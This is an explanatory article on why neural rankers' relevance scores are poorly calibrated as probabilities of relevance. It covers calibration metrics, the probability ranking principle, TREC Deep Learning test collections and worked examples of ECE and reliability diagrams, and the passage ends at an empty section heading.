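# Why neural rankers' relevance scores are poor estimates of the probability of relevance

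## Relevance scores, probabilities and what calibration means

A neural ranker is a neural network that takes a search query and a document and computes a relevance score, a number that a search engine uses to sort its results. Many rankers put this number on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can also be read as a probability, with a score of 0.9 meaning that the document has a 90% chance of being relevant. A ranker is calibrated if this reading is accurate, so that, for example, people find 90% of the documents with a score of 0.9 relevant.

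Human assessors usually find fewer relevant passages than rankers' scores imply. *Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the pairs of query and text passage that three rankers had scored above 0.9. Assessors had judged 66% of the pairs relevant for one ranker, 64% for another and 42% for the third.

### Three kinds of ranker

Search over millions of documents normally takes two steps, because a large network cannot score the whole collection for every query in reasonable time. A fast method first fetches some candidates, and the network then rescores only those. This second step is called reranking, and the model that does it is a reranker. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-step approach as common in real systems and gives BM25 as an example of the first step. BM25 scores a document by how often the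 query's words occur in it, with more weight on rare words.

The two steps affect probabilities as well as speed. Suppose a collection holds nine million passages, twenty of which are relevant to a query. If fifteen of the twenty are among the hundred candidates from the first step, the share of relevant passages, known as the base rate, rises from about two in a million to 15%. A probability estimated for one of these sets is therefore badly wrong for the other.

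An embedding model converts the query into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and converts each document into another vector separately. The score is the similarity of the two, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

*ICLERB* (2024), a benchmark of retrieval models, uses cosine similarity as the score for its embedding models. Since a document's vector does not depend on the query, a search engine can compute all the document vectors in advance, which makes embedding models fast enough for the first step. A cosine measures an angle and lies between −1 and 1, so there is no reason why 80% of the query-document pairs with a cosine of 0.8 should be relevant.

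A cross-encoder takes the query and the document as one input, so each word of the query can affect how the network processes each word of the document. Javdan, Krishnamoorthy and Baysal (2025) note in *CREST*, a study of fault-report search at the telecoms company Ericsson, that this gives stronger estimates of relevance but takes a lot of computation. The network has to run once for every query-document pair. Its output is a logit, a number that can take any value, positive or negative. Some cross-encoders output two logits. In *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, Penha and Hauff (2021) ranked candidate replies to a conversation with BERT, a language network from 2018. They joined the conversation and reply with a separator mark, passed the result through BERT, and fed its summary vector to a small final layer that produced one logit for "relevant" and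 one for "non-relevant".

A general language model can also serve as a ranker. The developer writes a prompt that contains the query, the document and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether the document meets the need, as in *MIPR* (2026), a benchmark for product search. Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The score depends only on the logits for "yes" and "no", so the model does not have to write an answer. The Qwen3 rerankers, introduced in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, take their score from the likelihoods of the same two tokens.

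Some prompts offer several levels of relevance instead of two. Zhuang and colleagues used four, and added the probabilities of the top two to get the probability that a passage is relevant. One of their rankers, which produced the 66% above, was Jev, a decision model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model is a language model tuned to return probabilities for the possible answers to a question instead of text, and TypeSafe promises that Jev's probabilities are calibrated.

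### From a logit to a number between 0 and 1

The step that makes a logit look like a probability is the sigmoid function:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid function turns a logit of −2 into a probability of 0.12, 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and 4 into 0.98. It never reaches 0 or 1, and it preserves the order of scores. Its inverse is s = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds of relevance by about 2.7.

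With two logits, the usual conversion is the softmax, which divides the exponential of one logit by the sum of both exponentials:

p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(z_yes) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no))), or σ(z_yes − z_no). *MIPR* points out this equivalence, and the official code of one of its rerankers uses it to avoid computing logits for the whole vocabulary. A language model with a yes/no prompt therefore produces its score in the same way as a cross-encoder with a single logit, by passing one unbounded number through a sigmoid.

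The sigmoid's output, before anyone fits a correction to it, is the ranker's native probability. The sigmoid maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, whether or not that value matches how often pairs are relevant. A logit of 2 becomes 0.88 whether 88% or 40% of the pairs with that logit are relevant. Any agreement with real frequencies must come from how the developers trained the network.

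### Calibration and discrimination

A ranker is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(relevant | predicted probability = p) = p

Suppose a ranker assigns 0.7 to 200 query-document pairs. If it is calibrated, assessors will mark about 140 of them relevant. If they mark only 90, the observed frequency is 45%, and the ranker overestimates the probability of relevance by 25 percentage points at that value. A calibrated ranker's predictions must match the observed frequencies at every value. A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against prediction across the whole range.

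Calibration is defined over groups of query-passage pairs, because a single passage is either relevant or not, and one judgment cannot refute a prediction of 0.7. It also depends on who judges relevance and what they judge. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) points out that a probability of relevance can be called calibrated only after fixing what counts as relevant and how common relevant passages are. For example, a passage about the history of the Eiffel Tower is relevant to a query about its height under a loose definition but not under a strict one, so a single predicted probability cannot match the frequency of relevant passages under both.

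Miscalibration comes in two forms, which the literature often conflates. Overprediction means the probabilities are too high on average. For example, a ranker overpredicts if its predictions average 0.5 on a set where 20% of the pairs are relevant. Overconfidence, in the strict sense, means the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. Suppose a ranker assigns 0.9 to half the pairs and 0.1 to the other half, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are relevant. The ranker is overconfident, even though its average prediction of 0.5 matches the overall share of relevant pairs. Zhuang and colleagues use the word "overconfident" but mainly describe overprediction, since the observed frequencies for the rankers they plot are well below the predictions.

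Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well the scores separate relevant from non-relevant pairs, whatever scale they are on. One measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly drawn relevant pair has a higher score than a randomly drawn non-relevant one, with ties counting half. Three invented rankers show how much a ranker's calibration and discrimination can differ. All three score the same 1,000 pairs, 200 of which are relevant. Rankers B and C pick out the same 200 pairs as promising, and 160 of these are relevant.

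| Ranker | Score for the 200 promising pairs (160 relevant) | Score for the other 800 pairs (40 relevant) | Calibrated | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | 0.5 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | yes | 0.875 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.60 | no | 0.875 |

Ranker A gives every pair the base rate, 0.20. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the pairs are relevant, but they are useless for sorting. Ranker C sorts exactly as well as B, but adding up its probabilities to estimate the number of relevant pairs gives 678 instead of 200.

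### The probability ranking principle

The idea that search systems should use probabilities is much older than neural networks. Under the probability ranking principle, the classic statement of this idea, a system serves a user as well as its data allow if it ranks documents by decreasing probability of relevance to that user. The fuller wording in van Rijsbergen's chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* (1979) also requires the system to estimate these probabilities as accurately as it can from its data. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle follows from certain assumptions and fails without them. Robertson credited the principle to W. S. Cooper, who had also questioned it.

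In Robertson's analysis, the main difficulty is that the principle treats each document separately. Two copies of the same news report have the same probability of relevance, so the principle can put them side by side at the top, although a reader needs only one. Van Rijsbergen added that the result covers one query at a time and does not establish that average performance over many queries will be optimal.

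Gordon and Lenk (1991), in *A utility theoretic examination of the probability ranking principle in information retrieval*, restated the assumptions as three conditions. The probabilities must be well calibrated. The system must report them with certainty, as a single value such as 0.8 rather than a range such as 0.5 to 0.95. The user must judge the relevance of each document independently of the others. Gordon and Lenk proved that when all three conditions hold, picking the documents with the highest probabilities maximises the utility that the user gets from the relevant ones. In *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992), they showed that the ranking can fall short of the best expected utility when one of the conditions fails. Their work made calibration a condition for good ranking in the theory of search, even though sorting uses only the order of the probabilities.

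The same theory also yields a rule for where to stop, and there the values themselves do the work. Van Rijsbergen derived it from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let c₁ be the cost of returning a non-relevant document and c₂ the cost of missing a relevant one. Returning a document with probability p has an expected cost of c₁(1 − p), and leaving it out has an expected cost of c₂p. Returning it is the cheaper choice when

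p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.2. Ranker C from the table would return all 1,000 pairs at either threshold, because its lowest score is 0.60.

### Uses that depend on the value of a score

Stopping rules of this kind have become more important with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using passages supplied by a search step. As Zhuang and colleagues note, every passage takes up room in the model's input and irrelevant ones can distract it, so developers want to drop the weak passages before passing the rest to the model. Keeping a fixed number of passages per query is crude, since one question may have thirty useful passages and another only two. A score threshold adapts to the query, provided that a given score means the same thing for every query.

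A sorted list has a top entry even when nothing in the collection is relevant. To decide that no answer exists, a system needs some absolute measure of how good the best candidate is. Penha and Hauff tested the ability to detect missing answers by deleting the correct reply from half of their candidate lists. A system that detects such a list can ask the user a clarifying question instead of returning a wrong reply.

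Merging scores from several models raises a similar problem. Javdan and colleagues trained separate models for different parts of a fault report, such as the conditions under which the fault occurred and its impact, and combined their scores in a weighted sum. If 0.7 from one model and 0.4 from another correspond to the same actual frequency of relevance, the sum favours the first model without justification. Ericsson's engineers also see the individual scores, and they will read meaning into a 0.7 even if it is uncalibrated.

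In advertising, errors in predicted probabilities can reduce income, although the predicted event is a click rather than relevance. Where advertisers pay per click, the expected income from showing an ad is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. If a model predicts twice the true probability for one ad and the correct probability for another, the platform may show the less profitable ad.

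### The test collections

To measure calibration, researchers need human verdicts, including many verdicts that a passage is not relevant. The main source of these is the Deep Learning track of TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, for which assessors at the US standards institute NIST judge the results that research groups submit. The track ran from 2019 to 2023, and researchers refer to its five test sets as DL19 to DL23. The assessors graded passages on a four-point scale:

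- 3, perfectly relevant: the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: it seems to be on the topic but does not answer the query.
- 0, irrelevant: it has nothing to do with the query.

For measures that need binary labels, grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. An on-topic passage that does not answer the query therefore counts as non-relevant, and a ranker that rewards topical similarity will overestimate the probability of relevance for such passages.

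| Test set | Judged queries (passage task) | Passages in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| DL19 | 43 | 8.8 million |
| DL20 | 54 | 8.8 million |
| DL21 | 53 | 138 million |
| DL22 | 76 | 138 million |
| DL23 | 82 | 138 million |

There are few queries, but each has many relevance judgments. *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) lists 9,260 passage judgments for DL19 and 11,386 for DL20. In 2021 the organisers moved to a new and much larger collection (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*), so a correction fitted on DL19 and tested on DL21 has to work on different queries and different texts. The last edition also included queries written by language models (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*).

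The base rate in these sets depends partly on how the organisers chose the queries. For DL22, the assessors discarded a query if at least half of the first passages they judged were relevant, or if none was. At the end, they kept only queries that had more than three relevant passages and for which less than 40% of the judged passages were relevant (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). The share of relevant passages in DL22 therefore differs from the share in everyday search. Calibration studies narrow the data further. Zhuang and colleagues used only BM25 candidates that an assessor had judged, which left 2,257 pairs in DL19, 2,859 in DL20 and 2,786 in DL21.

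MS MARCO, from which the track took its passages, is the usual training set for neural rankers, but it has a different kind of label. Crowd workers saw a query from Microsoft's search engine Bing with up to ten passages, wrote an answer if they could, and marked the passages they had used. The 502,940 training queries of the 2019 passage task have 532,761 such marks, or about one per query. There are no negative labels, so an unmarked passage may be irrelevant, or it may answer the query but never have been shown to a worker.

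BEIR, a 2021 benchmark, combines search collections from many fields so that researchers can test rankers on material unlike their training data. Zhuang and colleagues used eight of its collections and Dinzinger and colleagues five, including TREC-COVID (research papers on the coronavirus), SciFact (scientific claims) and Touché (arguments on disputed questions). Most of this work concerns ranking. Zhuang and colleagues measured calibration on only four BEIR collections, which include documents explicitly judged non-relevant (TREC-COVID, DBPedia-Entity, TREC-NEWS and Robust04). They counted a document as relevant if its grade was 1 or higher, a lower threshold than TREC uses for passages.

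## Why a good ranking can hide bad probabilities

Researchers usually compare rankers by nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results. This metric depends only on the order of the documents, so a ranker can do well on it even if its probabilities are far too high.

### Measures that depend only on order

The abbreviation nDCG stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each relevant document earns credit, and the credit shrinks further down the list. If y_r is the relevance grade of the document at rank r, then

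DCG = Σ y_r / log₂(1 + r)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

nDCG@10 counts only the top 10 ranks. If a list of four documents has relevant ones at ranks 1 and 3, its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 0.92. The formula uses only the order the scores produce, not the scores themselves, so two rankers that produce the same order have the same nDCG on every dataset, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*.

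AUC also stays the same when any strictly increasing function g is applied to all the scores. Since g(s₁) > g(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, every comparison between two documents has the same result as before. In the list above, the AUC is 0.75 because the relevant document has the higher score in three of the four possible comparisons, and it is still 0.75 after g is applied. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds that g must be strictly increasing, because a function that maps different scores to the same value creates ties, which can change the AUC.

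Rounding is one such function. Jev returns probabilities with two decimals, so many documents are tied. When Zhuang and colleagues gave it three relevance levels instead of two, its average nDCG@10 fell by 0.008 with ties kept in BM25 order, but rose by 0.011 with ties broken at random.

Adding a constant to every logit creates no ties, but it can make the probabilities much less accurate. The table shows four documents before and after a shift of 3, which multiplies the odds of relevance by about 20.

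| Document | True probability | Logit | Logit + 3 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 3.41 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −3.89 | −0.89 | 0.29 |

The order doesn't change, so nDCG and AUC don't either. But the expected number of relevant documents, which is the sum of the probabilities, rises from 1.02 to about 2.85.

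That sum has practical uses. Zhuang and colleagues use it to decide how many documents to return, by choosing the number k that maximises

2 (p₁ + … + p_k) / (k + sum of all p)

This expression estimates F1, which combines the share of returned documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the system returns. The rule returns two documents with the true probabilities but three with the shifted ones, although the third has only a 10% chance of being relevant.

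### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the 0/1 label, does depend on the values. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the N query-document pairs by predicted probability. Let group k contain n_k pairs with prediction p_k, let o_k be the share of them that are relevant, and let o be the base rate over all pairs. Then

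reliability = (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o (1 − o)

The name "reliability" is misleading because the term measures calibration error, so it is zero for a calibrated ranker. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is high when the groups differ a lot in how often their pairs are relevant. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

According to *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reliability and resolution are also differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts: the one issued, the same one after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Among the three invented rankers in the earlier table, C is the issued forecast, B is C after perfect recalibration, and A always gives the base rate.

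| Ranker | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.070 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.249 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.319 | 0.875 |

C's reliability term equals its Brier score minus B's. B and C have the same resolution, which equals A's Brier score minus B's. C's Brier score is twice as bad as A's, even though A provides no ranking.

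A strictly increasing change to the scores doesn't alter the groups or their observed frequencies, so it affects only the reliability term. Ranking measures don't depend on that term. They measure roughly the same thing as resolution, except that resolution doesn't depend on whether the groups with higher observed frequencies get higher scores. If B gave 0.05 to the promising pairs and 0.80 to the others, its resolution would still be 0.09, but its AUC would drop to 0.125.

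The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg drew the same distinction by comparing how much information forecasts contain. One forecaster is at least as well informed as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could reproduce the second one's. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) generalises this idea and shows that being better informed improves the resolution term. Rescaling cannot supply information that the scores lack. Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather forecasts, where statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. *proxymate* (2026) likewise concludes that a score with a poor AUC needs retraining, new inputs or a different model.

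Real rankers can also rank well but give bad probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues tested three cross-encoders on DL21. The models' AUCs were between 0.766 and 0.823, so their scores carried information about relevance. But their native Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.280 for bge-reranker-v2-m3, 0.327 for monoT5-3B and 0.476 for MiniLM. All three are worse than 0.25, the score from giving every pair a probability of 0.5, whatever the labels are.

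A model can also have a good Brier score but produce a useless ranking. Flach and Matsubara (2008) point out that good probability estimates are trivially easy to get when one class is much more common than the other. If 2% of pairs are relevant, predicting 0.02 for every pair gives a Brier score of just under 0.02 but doesn't rank them.

### What the probability ranking principle needs

Penha and Hauff, citing Gordon and Lenk, state that ranking optimally under the probability ranking principle requires a calibrated model. This requirement is too strong for a single query with binary relevance.

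The proof of the principle shows why. In the version given by Fuhr (1992) in *Probabilistic Models in Information Retrieval*, retrieving a relevant document has cost C and retrieving a non-relevant one has the higher cost C̄. A document with probability p then has an expected cost of

C p + C̄ (1 − p) = C̄ − (C̄ − C) p

The expected loss from retrieving a document falls as its p rises, so the system should retrieve the document with the highest p next. That choice depends only on which probability is larger, not on how much larger it is, so the shifted probabilities in the four-document example still give the optimal order.

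Classical search models exploited this freedom. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive BM25 by starting from the probability of relevance and simplifying it in ways that preserve the order. They write the odds of relevance as a product of two factors:

odds(relevant | document, query) = [P(document | relevant, query) / P(document | non-relevant, query)] × odds(relevant | query)

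The last factor, the prior odds for the query, is the same for every document, so they drop it. They warn that the prior odds would be hard to estimate and that the finished formula is hard to convert back into a probability. This is a problem in adaptive filtering, where a system may need an explicit probability for each document rather than a place in a list.

Gordon and Lenk's theorem is compatible with all of this, because it shows that their three conditions are sufficient for an optimal ranking but leaves open whether calibration is necessary. They later showed that the ranking "can be suboptimal" when a condition fails, so some failures may do no harm. Ranking documents for one query requires only that those with higher scores be relevant more often. This is a weaker property than calibration, which guarantees it by making the observed frequency of relevance equal the score.

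However, a calibrated ranker may not order documents as well as their text would allow. Ranker A, for example, is calibrated but leaves every document tied. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that the ranker with the highest possible AUC must be a strictly increasing function of the true probability, so calibrating it recovers the true probabilities exactly.

Graded relevance is an exception, because wrong probabilities can change the ranking even within one query. Fuhr notes that with several grades a system has to rank by expected cost, the sum of each grade's cost times its probability, and the actual values no longer cancel out. Suppose a document's value to the reader equals its grade, from 0 to 3. Document X has a 50% chance of grade 3, document Y has an 80% chance of grade 2, and both are otherwise grade 0. Their expected grades are 1.5 and 1.6, so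 Y belongs first. A ranker that overestimates X's chance at 60% computes 1.8 for X and puts it first. Zhuang and colleagues ranked documents by expected grade in their BEIR tests of language models.

### Errors that change the order

A uniform shift preserves the order because it changes every document's logit by the same amount. Suppose instead that documents 2 and 3 in the four-document example are forum posts, and that the ranker adds 3 to the logits of forum posts only. Their estimated probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.69, and both move ahead of document 1, at 0.60. The chance that the top result is relevant drops from 60% to 30%, and the expected DCG drops from 0.85 to 0.67. With enough queries, a ranking measure will detect this decline.

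Errors of this sort can cancel out in an overall check of calibration. A ranker might give a score of 0.5 to equal numbers of forum posts and encyclopaedia articles, when 30% of the posts and 70% of the articles are relevant. Half of these documents are then relevant, which matches the score, but the order would improve if the ranker placed the articles above the posts.

The order also suffers when the curve in the reliability diagram falls anywhere. Suppose a ranker gives 0.95 to 100 pairs, 40 of them relevant, and 0.85 to another 100, 60 of them relevant. Sorting by score puts the worse group first, and no strictly increasing correction can swap the groups. Giving both groups a probability of 0.50 would calibrate them and raise the AUC slightly. When a relevant pair from one group is compared with a non-relevant pair from the other, the relevant pair has the higher score only 31% of the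 time, whereas the ties created by merging the groups each count as half.

### Merging queries, collections and models

Many systems compare scores from separate rankings. A company may search its manuals with one ranker and its support tickets with another, then merge the results by score. Suppose documents 1 and 3 come from the manuals, with accurate probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, and documents 2 and 4 come from the tickets, whose ranker adds 3 to every logit. Each list is in the right order, but merging them puts document 2 first with 0.90, followed by document 1 (0.60), document 4 (0.29) and document 3 (0.10). Document 4 now ranks above document 3, even though it has a 2% chance of being relevant and document 3 has a 10% chance.

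Offsets between queries have the same effect on any measure that pools documents across queries. For example, two queries might each have two relevant documents with logits 2 and 1 and two non-relevant ones with logits −1 and −2. Pooling the two queries gives 16 pairs of a relevant and a non-relevant document. The relevant document scores higher in every pair, so the pooled AUC is 1. Adding 5 to every logit of the second query raises its non-relevant documents to 4 and 3, above both relevant documents of the first query. Four pairs are now in the wrong order, and the pooled AUC falls to 0.75. Within each query the AUC is still 1, and so is nDCG, which researchers compute for each query and then average.

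Most comparisons in a pooled AUC are between passages for different queries. If the 53 queries of DL21 all had the same numbers of relevant and non-relevant passages, only one comparison in 53 would involve two passages for the same query. In *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, a study of Google's search advertising, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) avoid comparisons between queries by computing the AUC for each query and averaging. Zhuang and colleagues define theirs over random pairs from the whole set, so it reflects both the order within queries and the consistency of the scale between them. On DL21, bge-reranker-v2-m3 is 0.045 ahead of MiniLM in AUC but only 0.007 ahead in nDCG@10. Query offsets may explain part of this difference, but we can't tell from these two figures because AUC also covers passages below the top ten.

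Accurate probabilities should be higher for a query with many relevant candidates than for one with few. Scores that omit the prior odds, such as BM25's, don't reflect this difference. In van Rijsbergen's derivation in *Probabilistic Retrieval*, the prior odds are part of a constant that acts as the cut-off and varies from query to query, so applying one threshold to every query has the same problem as merging.

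Platt scaling cannot remove such offsets because it applies the same slope and intercept to every query. With a positive slope it is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of scores pooled across queries, including the mistakes. Removing the offsets would require a separate intercept for each query, but a new query has no relevance judgments from which to estimate one.

### Choosing a ranker by nDCG

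Developers who pick the model or training checkpoint with the highest nDCG are not selecting for the scale of the scores. Prati and Johari (2026) make this precise in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, using the idea of a strictly proper measure, whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is strictly proper, but they prove that DCG never is, since any other set of probabilities in the same order does equally well. A developer who tunes a ranker for DCG therefore has no reason to prefer the true probabilities in the four-document example to the shifted ones.

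In Zhuang and colleagues' results for DL21, the three cross-encoders had nearly the same nDCG@10, from 0.655 to 0.668, but their expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed relevance, ranged from 0.291 to 0.503. MonoT5-3B had the highest nDCG@10, but its calibration error of 0.359 was worse than that of bge-reranker-v2-m3, whose nDCG@10 was only 0.006 lower.

A better ranker can have better or worse probabilities. Jev had a higher nDCG@10 and a lower calibration error than all three cross-encoders, but Yan and colleagues found that a softmax training loss improved nDCG@10 and made calibration much worse. The scale of a single model's scores can also change while its ranking barely does, as happened when Zhuang and colleagues changed the wording of Jev's question. A developer who needs usable probabilities has to evaluate them separately from the ranking, on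 pairs with human judgments.

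## Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error, step by step

Researchers check a ranker's calibration by grouping its predictions and comparing each group with human judgments. They plot the results in a reliability diagram or summarize them in a single number, usually the expected calibration error (ECE). The arithmetic is simple, but the choices made before it can greatly change the result.

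### Preparing the predictions

Checking calibration requires query-document pairs that a person has judged. Zhuang and colleagues therefore had to drop nearly half of the roughly 5,300 BM25 candidates on DL21. Counting the unjudged pairs as non-relevant would have lowered the observed share of relevant passages, perhaps below its true value.

The researcher then decides which grades count as relevant. For TREC passages, Zhuang et al. and Dinzinger et al. both kept TREC's own threshold, grade 2. To match this threshold, Dinzinger et al. asked their language models whether the passage answers the query.

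The researcher also has to convert each score to a probability. Cosine similarity has no standard conversion, so the researcher must choose one, and the check then tests that choice as much as the ranker.

### A worked example

Suppose a ranker has given probabilities to 200 judged pairs, 42 of which are relevant. The table sorts the pairs into four bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's mean prediction with its observed share of relevant pairs.

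| Bin | Pairs | Mean prediction | Relevant pairs | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 40 | 0.35 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0450 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.0425 |

The reliability diagram has one point per bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. Here the points are (0.05, 0.02), (0.35, 0.20), (0.70, 0.40) and (0.95, 0.67), all below the diagonal. The horizontal position should be the bin's mean prediction, not its midpoint. The lowest bin's midpoint is 0.125, which would make its gap look like 0.105 instead of 0.03.

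The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |p_k − o_k|

N is the number of pairs, n_k the number in bin k, p_k their mean prediction and o_k the share of them that are relevant. The last column of the table adds up to 0.1325.

This ranker's predictions average 0.3425 and 21% of the pairs are relevant, so it overpredicts by 0.1325 overall. This equals the ECE because the average prediction is too high in every bin. If 8 of the 100 pairs in the lowest bin were relevant instead of 2, the average prediction in that bin would be too low by 0.03. The ECE would still be 0.1325, because the formula ignores the direction of a gap, but the overall overprediction would fall to 0.1025. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low.

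The grade threshold can affect measured calibration as much as the ranker does. Suppose six of the ten non-relevant pairs in the top bin have grade 1, meaning on topic but without an answer. Counting grade 1 as relevant would raise the observed share of relevant pairs in that bin from 67% to 87% and reduce its gap from 0.28 to 0.08.

### Equal-width and equal-size bins

The bins in the example have equal width, each covering a quarter of the scale. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines ECE with equal-width bins, and Dinzinger and colleagues use fifteen of them. Equal-width bins are easy to compare across rankers, but some may hold very few pairs.

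Equal-size bins each hold the same number of pairs. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images, uses fifteen of them because equal-width bins can be empty at the high end when positive cases are rare, as relevant documents often are. Equal-size bins give every point on the diagram similar statistical support, but they can group very different predictions together. If the 200 pairs in the example were split into four bins of 50, two bins would fall below 0.25, and the top bin would combine all the pairs above 0.75 with twenty from the equal-width bin below.

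When many predictions are tied, equal-size bins may have to separate pairs with identical predictions, and any boundary between such pairs is arbitrary. In DL21, Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 of the 2,786 pairs, enough to fill more than three of ten equal-size bins.

In the worked example, changing the number or type of bins would not affect the ECE as long as the predictions in every new bin were still too high on average, because the weighted gaps would still add up to the overall overprediction. In other cases, the choice of bins can change the ECE, which is one of its several biases.

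### The largest gap and log loss

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.30 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It does not weight bins by size, so a bin containing only one non-relevant pair with a prediction of 0.6 would raise it to 0.6.

Log loss needs no bins. With y = 1 for a relevant pair and 0 for any other, it is

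log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The log loss for a prediction of 0.9 is 0.11 if the pair is relevant and 2.30 if it isn't. For a prediction of 0.99, the loss on a pair that isn't relevant doubles to 4.61. Like the Brier score, log loss is strictly proper and reflects both calibration and discrimination.

A wrong prediction of exactly 0 or 1 would have an infinite log loss, so researchers first move these predictions slightly inwards. Zhuang and colleagues use 0.000001 and 0.999999 as the limits, which caps the log loss of one pair at 13.8. Of Jev's 1,006 extreme predictions on DL21, 158 contradicted the assessors. Those 158 pairs account for about 60% of its log loss of 1.315, but only about 27% of its Brier score, in which the penalty for one pair is at most 1. Limits of 0.001 and 0.999 would have reduced the log loss to about 0.92 with no change to the ranker.

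### Reading the shape of the curve

A reliability diagram shows where on the scale the predictions are too high or too low. The table gives the observed share of relevant pairs at five predicted values for some invented rankers.

| Predicted probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Overconfidence | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
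| Underconfidence | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Overprediction and overconfidence | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Ordering error | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

A curve wholly below the diagonal means that the predicted probabilities are too high, and one wholly above it means that they are too low. In this row the curve is below the diagonal because the ranker's logits are all too high by 1. The DL21 curves that Zhuang and colleagues plot for Jev, MiniLM and the language model FLAN-UL2 also lie wholly below the diagonal.

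An overconfident ranker's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it at the low end and below it at the high end. Pairs with a prediction of 0.10 are relevant 25% of the time, and pairs with a prediction of 0.90 only 75%. The logits in this row are twice as far from zero as they should be. If the predictions are spread evenly over the five values, their average matches the base rate, but the ECE is still 0.10. In the extreme case, the curve is flat at the base rate, and the scores carry no information about relevance.

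Underconfidence produces the reverse, a curve that is steeper than the diagonal. The ranker separates the pairs better than its cautious probabilities suggest.

A ranker can both overpredict and be overconfident. Its curve may then start close to the diagonal and fall further below it as the predictions rise. Someone who looks only at the high end can't tell this combination from overprediction alone, since both curves are below the diagonal there.

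In the last row, the curve drops between 0.50 and 0.70. No increasing correction can repair this kind of ordering error, but the drop may be due to chance. With 30 pairs in each of the two bins, the difference between their observed shares has a standard error of about 0.13, so a drop of 0.15 is weak evidence of a real error. With 300 pairs in each, the standard error is about 0.04 and the drop is probably real.

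Readers therefore need the bin sizes to interpret a diagram, but the curve doesn't show them, as Guo and colleagues point out. They print a histogram of the predictions above each of their example diagrams. In the worked example with 200 pairs, the lowest point represents half the data and has the smallest gap. A reader who gives the four points equal weight would estimate an average gap of 0.19 instead of 0.13.

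### Penha and Hauff's study of BERT

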